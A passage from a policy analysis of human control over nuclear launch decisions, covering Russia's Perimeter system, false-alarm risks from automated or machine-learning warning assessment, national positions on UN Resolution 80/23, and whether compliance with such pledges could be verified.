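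Refusals also weaken deterrence. If officers refuse a share r of genuine orders, the chance that the reserve post retaliates after a real attack falls to 1 − r. Officers who see only the red light cannot tell false orders from genuine ones, so they will refuse both at the same rate (q = r). If that rate is one half, they halve both the number of mistaken launches and the chance of real retaliation, just as they would by tossing a coin. To catch mistakes without weakening deterrence, officers need information of their own, such as from a separate set of sensors or a radio that can still pick up a Moscow station, and a rule that only requires a person at the key does not provide it.

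### Why the warning stage is more dangerous

The calculation leaves out how often false orders arise. They should be very rare at the reserve post, because nuclear explosions have to come first. False or ambiguous warnings are far more common. According to the Senate report's figures in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, American command centres held a Missile Display Conference, the lowest level of alarm call, for between 1,500 and 2,000 events a year in 1979 and 1980. Fewer than 100 of these a year looked like potential threats to North America. NORAD also counted two or three occasions a year when computer or communications equipment sent out false information. If people stopped checking at this stage, there would be many more mistakes, even if they would have refused to act on only a modest share of false warnings.

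People cause some false alarms. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar unit in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode while showing the system to a senior party official, without warning his superiors. According to Podvig, the simulated Chinese missile attack set off an alarm in every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

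Machine learning could make such mistakes harder to catch. The officers in 1980 saw a few implausible numbers. If a trained system had shown them a detailed assessment, Podvig wrote in 2023, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the system had reached its conclusion. Saltini warns that operators may trust such a system too much or too little, which can distort decisions even when the system works properly. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) cites researchers who expect better models to make threat detection more reliable, but also points out that states keep many past close calls secret, so a model's training data would have gaps that its users could not see.

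For these reasons Podvig worries less about the bunker than about how warning data is assessed and, in Russia, how the preliminary command is issued. If machines did both, a false alarm could give the reserve post its authority and connect the launch links before any leader had agreed. An accidental explosion and a loss of contact might then be enough for a launch. Automating the assessment of warning data would be more directly dangerous in the United States, because American forces are prepared to launch on warning and no explosion would have to come first.

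## How far does the consensus reach, and could compliance be checked?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that humans decide, or should decide, whether to use nuclear weapons. Yet none of the nine voted for Resolution 80/23; as RSIS pointed out, six opposed it and three abstained. These votes date from late 2025. The General Assembly had the subject on its agenda again in autumn 2026, so some governments may have changed their positions since.

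| State | Public promise on human control | Vote on Resolution 80/23 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Lima statement (2024), on the decision | Abstained | Overstates the risks and touches on sensitive command systems |
| France | 2022 formula, Seoul Blueprint | Against | Says too little about AI's benefits |
| India | Statement at the UN (2025), on the decision | Abstained | Concepts not agreed, AI may help, a technology should not be stigmatised |
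| Israel | None known | Against | None |
| North Korea | None known | Against | None |
| Pakistan | Seoul Blueprint, and a statement at the UN (2025) on the decision | Abstained | Ignores risks outside command systems and differences in secrecy |
| Russia | National report (2026), "decisive human involvement and judgment" | Against | Premature, terms undefined, too sensitive |
| United Kingdom | 2022 formula, Seoul Blueprint | Against | Same as France |
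| United States | 2022 formula, Seoul Blueprint, Lima statement | Against | Same as France |

Pakistan has promised more in writing than China has. Su and colleagues list Pakistan among the states that endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, which is broader than the Lima statement.

### Why France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted no

France's *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025), delivered for all three governments that wrote the 2022 pledge, gives one reason for their votes, that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The next sentence repeats the pledge.

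That complaint cannot fully explain a vote against the text. Australia and Switzerland also wanted more about AI's benefits, but both voted for it. Japan and India made similar points and abstained, according to the United Nations transcript. The request to publish a national policy can't have been much of an obstacle either, since all three had already published one.

The three governments probably objected to the General Assembly taking charge of the subject. A government that makes its own pledge can also decide what it means. In the Assembly, states without nuclear weapons have a large majority and could tighten the wording at every session. All six original sponsors belong to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and in the same joint statement the three governments rejected any argument that it contributes to customary law. Three days later the American delegate told the committee that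 disarmament was not suffering from "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements", and asked sponsors to bring their nuclear resolutions every two or three years instead of annually. RSIS also suspects that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent new expectations from forming, though none of the three governments has said so.

Their stated reason still has some merit. US Strategic Command already regards AI as integral to its work, and critics of that work could have quoted a UN text that focused mainly on AI's dangers.

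### Why China, Pakistan and India abstained

China found "commendable elements" in the draft, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025). But it said some paragraphs overemphasised the security risks of military AI and touched on sensitive matters such as nuclear command systems, without addressing the legitimate concerns of nuclear-weapon states. Instead of repeating the Lima promise, the Chinese delegate spoke more vaguely of "people-centered" military AI and of keeping nuclear weapons controllable. The omission may not be significant, because he was covering several drafts in a few minutes.

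Pakistan said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. It complained that the draft was too narrow, because AI tools and autonomous weapons outside the nuclear command system can also cause escalation. A promise that a human will make the final decision does not give that person more time to decide, and Pakistan had recently had very little. Su and colleagues recall that during the conflict of May 2025, India struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres with BrahMos cruise missiles. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

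Pakistan also objected that the sponsors had overlooked differences in how much nuclear-armed states publish or share about their command systems.

India shared Russia's concern about undefined concepts. It added that AI might improve nuclear command and control, and argued against stigmatising a whole technology.

Israel and North Korea both spoke in the committee about other drafts, but Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists neither among the governments that explained their votes on this one. Any account of their motives is therefore guesswork. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly publish a policy on how it commands them. North Korea has a law providing for an "automatic" nuclear strike, which would be awkward to reconcile with a demand for human control.

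### Where the agreement stops

Hardly any government would defend letting a machine launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. Su and colleagues concluded in October 2025 that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had broadly accepted human control as an implicit norm, though the five had never jointly declared it.

Even this agreement may be weaker than it looks. Su and colleagues quote Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, who told a military newspaper in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". His reason was that the AI his forces were introducing for routine tasks had not yet been fully studied. This objection is technical, so better technology could remove it. It also doesn't apply to fixed rules like those Perimeter is thought to use, which the Rocket Forces have had forty years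 to study.

Governments have not agreed whether the norm covers machines without AI. The 2022 formula covers them by implication, but the nuclear-armed states that explained their votes on the resolution discussed AI and ignored the demand for control over older systems. Even some supporters were unsure what counts as AI. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on a paragraph in the preamble about malfunction, exploitation and intrusion, because it thought the wording confused general digital risks with those specific to AI. The Assembly kept that paragraph by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions.

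The nuclear-armed states' explanations did not mention decisions taken in advance. Several of these states have reason to avoid the subject, because a rule against prior authorisation would raise questions about British and Indian arrangements as well as Russian ones. British prime ministers write letters of last resort, and India's cabinet committee on security announced in January 2003 that it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliatory strikes.

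Governments disagree more openly about automated warning. France, the United Kingdom and the United States promise human involvement in "informing" a decision, but they also want recognition of what AI can do there. China's promise does not cover warning, although its forces may be moving towards faster reactions. Su and colleagues cite Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of the Chinese rocket force, who wrote in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed. A force that plans to fire that quickly will be tempted to let computers do more of the assessment.

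The nuclear powers also disagree on how much to publish. Pakistan, China and Russia all called the subject sensitive in some form. The three Western powers explained their refusal to support a text asking for published policies, and in the same statement criticised an unnamed nuclear-weapon state, evidently China, for an "opaque" build-up of its arsenal.

In closed meetings, according to Su and colleagues, officials from some states without nuclear weapons worried that insisting on human control might make a human decision to use those weapons look legitimate. The United States therefore left the principle out of the updated version of its 2023 political declaration on military AI when it sought other governments' support. Zimbabwe made a similar point publicly when it voted for Resolution 80/23, saying its vote was not a licence for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons.

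No nuclear-armed state has offered to let outsiders check its promise, and the Assembly did not ask for that.

### What could outsiders find out?

Arms control inspectors mostly count things, such as missiles, bombers and warheads under the now expired New START treaty. Perimeter's two modes may differ only by a switch, a relay or a line of code that determines whether a signal lights a lamp in front of an officer or goes straight to the transmitter.

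Satellites can photograph excavated rock, new antennas, power lines and traffic at the tunnel entrances. But the number of people entering the bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen would reveal little about whether officers or machines make the launch decision, because it needs cooks, guards and electricians either way. If the garrison shrank drastically, analysts might still suspect that machines had replaced the duty officers.

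The procurement records that reporters published in 2026 are slightly more informative. The filters and air conditioning suggest that the Defence Ministry expects people to keep working inside after an attack. That fits automated mode, but it fits automatic mode just as well if the crew stays on to maintain the equipment. Such records may also become unavailable, since the Russian authorities have already tried to restrict access to them.

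An exercise would show more of the system in operation. In 1984, American sensors tracked a command missile and then the missile it launched. A foreign government could do the same today and measure the time between the two flights. But the interval that matters comes earlier, between the launch conditions being met and the order going out. In an exercise, the nuclear explosions are simulated inside the command system, so outsiders would not know when that interval began. Even if they did, programmers could add a random delay that looked like human hesitation.

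Russia could invite observers to watch an officer send the order by hand. This would prove that the mode that relies on an officer works, but the system could still have a fully automatic mode that sends the order without one.

Inspectors inside the bunker could in principle do better. They would need to examine the software, confirm that it was the version the equipment ran, and make sure that nobody changed it after they left. A physical safeguard, such as a gap in the circuit that only a hand-operated switch can close, would be easier to understand. But the inspectors would have to establish that no other cable bypassed the switch, and Russia bought more than 600 kilometres of cable for the mountain. They would also have to repeat the work at every other reserve command post, including the airborne ones.

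Inspectors would also have trouble catching automatic mode in use, because the leaders would probably switch it on only in a crisis. Suppose they did so for two weeks in ten years, or about 0.4 percent of the time. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. If inspectors spent all 18 on this one bunker, arriving on random days, they would make 180 visits in ten years. The chance that at least one visit fell within those two weeks would be 1 − (1 − 0.00385)^180, or about 50 percent. In practice the chance would be close to zero, because a government expecting nuclear war would turn the inspectors away, and with a few hours' notice it could switch the mode off before they arrived.

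Insiders have so far revealed the most, including the automatic mode that Viktor Khalin described. A defector with the duty officers' standing orders could settle whether those officers may refuse to launch, which a photograph could not do. But insiders contradict one another, as they did in the Soviet interviews, and their knowledge goes out of date.

Outsiders are therefore more likely to discover that Russia has an automatic mode than that the mode has been switched on. A leak could reveal that Russia had built one despite promising not to. But Russia might keep a promise not to use one for decades, then break it in the first hour of a war, without anybody outside the chain of command knowing that anything had changed.

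### Why states would refuse to show more

Secrecy about launch conditions serves a purpose, since an attacker who knew them could try to prevent a launch. Inspectors would also learn where the antennas are, how many backup routes exist and which parts fail first. Any of this would help an attacker plan a decapitating strike. Intrusive inspection could therefore make Russia more afraid of such a strike and give it a stronger reason to rely on automatic mode, which inspection was supposed to prevent.

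The same objection applies in Washington. Russian inspectors would have to examine the software that interprets satellite and radar data at Strategic Command to check the American promise about "informing" decisions. If that software used machine learning, reading the code would not be enough, because a trained model's behaviour depends on its data and even its makers find it hard to predict. RSIS notes that states deliberately keep their command systems isolated and opaque.

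From 2007, the United Kingdom and Norway developed an "information barrier" for verifying warhead dismantlement. The device measures a secret object and shows inspectors only whether it passes the test. A similar device might confirm that a manual switch is present without revealing the rest of the circuit. But the inspecting and inspected governments would both have to trust the device, and it could check only the equipment connected to it.

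Even the study of verification is contentious. In the same session, the First Committee voted 167 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to approve a UN group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. The United States voted against it because of the cost. Russia objected to building a "universal verification toolbox" before anyone had negotiated a treaty to verify. It said it would not take part and would give the group's work no weight in later negotiations, according to the United Nations transcript of 30 October. Pakistan agreed that verification belongs in a specific treaty, but voted for the group anyway. France, China and India also voted in favour. The group will deal with disarmament, which is easier to verify than a launch procedure.

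### What governments could do instead

Su and colleagues recommend steps that fall short of an inspection system, and most of them rely on governments to describe their own conduct. The table covers several of these steps and a few other possibilities, with an assessment of whether Russia could accept each one without giving up Perimeter.

| Measure | Compatible with automated mode? | Compatible with automatic mode? | Main obstacle for Russia |
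|---|---|---|---|
| National declaration that humans decide | Yes | Yes, if switching it on counts as deciding | None, it has already made one |
| Shared definitions | Yes | Depends on the definition of control | Loss of useful ambiguity |
| Exchanges among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states | Yes | Yes | It has ruled out risk-reduction measures in that group |
| Ban on autonomous nuclear delivery vehicles | Yes | Yes | The Poseidon underwater drone |
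| Promise not to attack command posts or warning radars | Yes | Yes | Ukraine would have to join |
| Internal safety review | Yes | Yes, unless the reviewers advise against it | None, if the results stay secret |
| Notice to the adversary when automatic mode is on | Yes | Yes | Admitting that the mode exists |
| Pledge that a person sends every launch order after an attack has begun | Yes | No | Giving up automatic mode |
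| Inspection of reserve command posts | In principle | No, if inspectors must certify that it is absent | Secrecy |

National declarations are the easiest option and therefore the weakest. Su and colleagues suggest reinforcing them with a declaration endorsed by the UN Security Council. Russia and the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states each have a veto there, so the wording would probably be no stronger than what all five already say, though they would be saying it together for the first time.

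Shared definitions would be useful. Russian engineers already distinguish sharply between "automated" and "automatic" systems, and the other nuclear powers could adopt that distinction without learning anything secret. Russia has demanded agreed terms, so it would find such talks hard to refuse. "Control" would be harder to define. If the other powers applied Moscow's view that control need not be direct to nuclear launch, switching on automatic mode might satisfy the definition. A loose definition might be worse than none, because it would give that arrangement international approval.

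Talks among the five could start with something narrower, such as which features of an AI system would alarm the other side. Su and colleagues think discussions framed as risk reduction, in small or larger groups, have the best short-term prospects. Russia's present refusal is a serious obstacle. The talks would also leave out the four other nuclear-armed states, including North Korea, whose law makes it one of the states most worth asking.

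Su and colleagues say an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems could be a "concrete and easily achievable goal" because no state is thought to operate one yet. That seems optimistic, since they also mention Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone reportedly meant to operate autonomously. The American delegate told the First Committee in November 2025 that Russia had just tested it. A ban on delivery vehicles would also not cover Perimeter, because its command missiles carry transmitters and its automatic mode concerns the order to launch. Extending the ban to systems that issue launch orders would cover the automatic mode, but would make the ban much harder for Russia to accept.

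Other proposals would make a mistake less likely whatever the equipment does. Su and colleagues point to the Soviet-American agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989), which regulated behaviour rather than weapons. They also report that Ukrainian drones have damaged Russian early-warning radars. A promise not to attack such radars or the links between command posts would protect the information Russian officers need to recognise a false alarm. It would also make conventional bombing less likely to meet one of Perimeter's launch conditions. Russia would benefit immediately, but Ukraine, whose cities Russia is bombing, would want something in return.

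Su and colleagues also suggest a shutdown mechanism for AI in nuclear systems, modelled on a commitment technology companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. For Perimeter, the switch would have to be inside the bunker, with an officer authorised to use it, because a switch in Moscow would be useless once the communication lines were down.

Both the Soviet proposal of 1985 and the recent proposal for an American dead hand included notifying the adversary. This measure has the unusual advantage of serving both openness and deterrence. Russia could send the notice over its existing emergency lines. In a crisis, though, the message would also be a nuclear threat, and the recipient could not tell whether it was true.

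Only more exact wording would close the gap in the existing pledges. A government could promise to send no nuclear launch order unless a person decides, after an attack has begun, to send it. Perimeter would meet that condition if its officers may refuse, even if the silos could still launch without their crews, but automatic mode would not. Russia could therefore sign and keep the bunker, the command missiles and the officers, which are all it needs for the system Yarynich described.

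Russia might hesitate to accept a norm of human control because it would lose the ability to threaten retaliation even if nobody were left to order it. Other governments might hesitate too. For example, a British submarine captain acting on a letter that orders retaliation takes the final step himself, but the British government would have to say whether he is making the decision or following an order.

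If that pledge proved too strict, a time limit could reduce the danger of prior authorisation. The leaders' authorisation would lapse after, say, a day unless they renewed it. This would hardly weaken deterrence of a surprise missile strike, because the warheads would land well within the day. In a long war, the limit would stop an old authorisation from causing a launch weeks later. But an enemy might cut off the leaders with conventional weapons, wait for the authorisation to lapse and only then use nuclear weapons. Russia's planners would surely notice this and might ask for a period so long that the limit meant little.

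No outsider could verify either promise in peacetime. The promises would still give Russian officers and engineers a written standard for judging their orders, and if an insider later leaked those orders, other governments could check them against the same standard.
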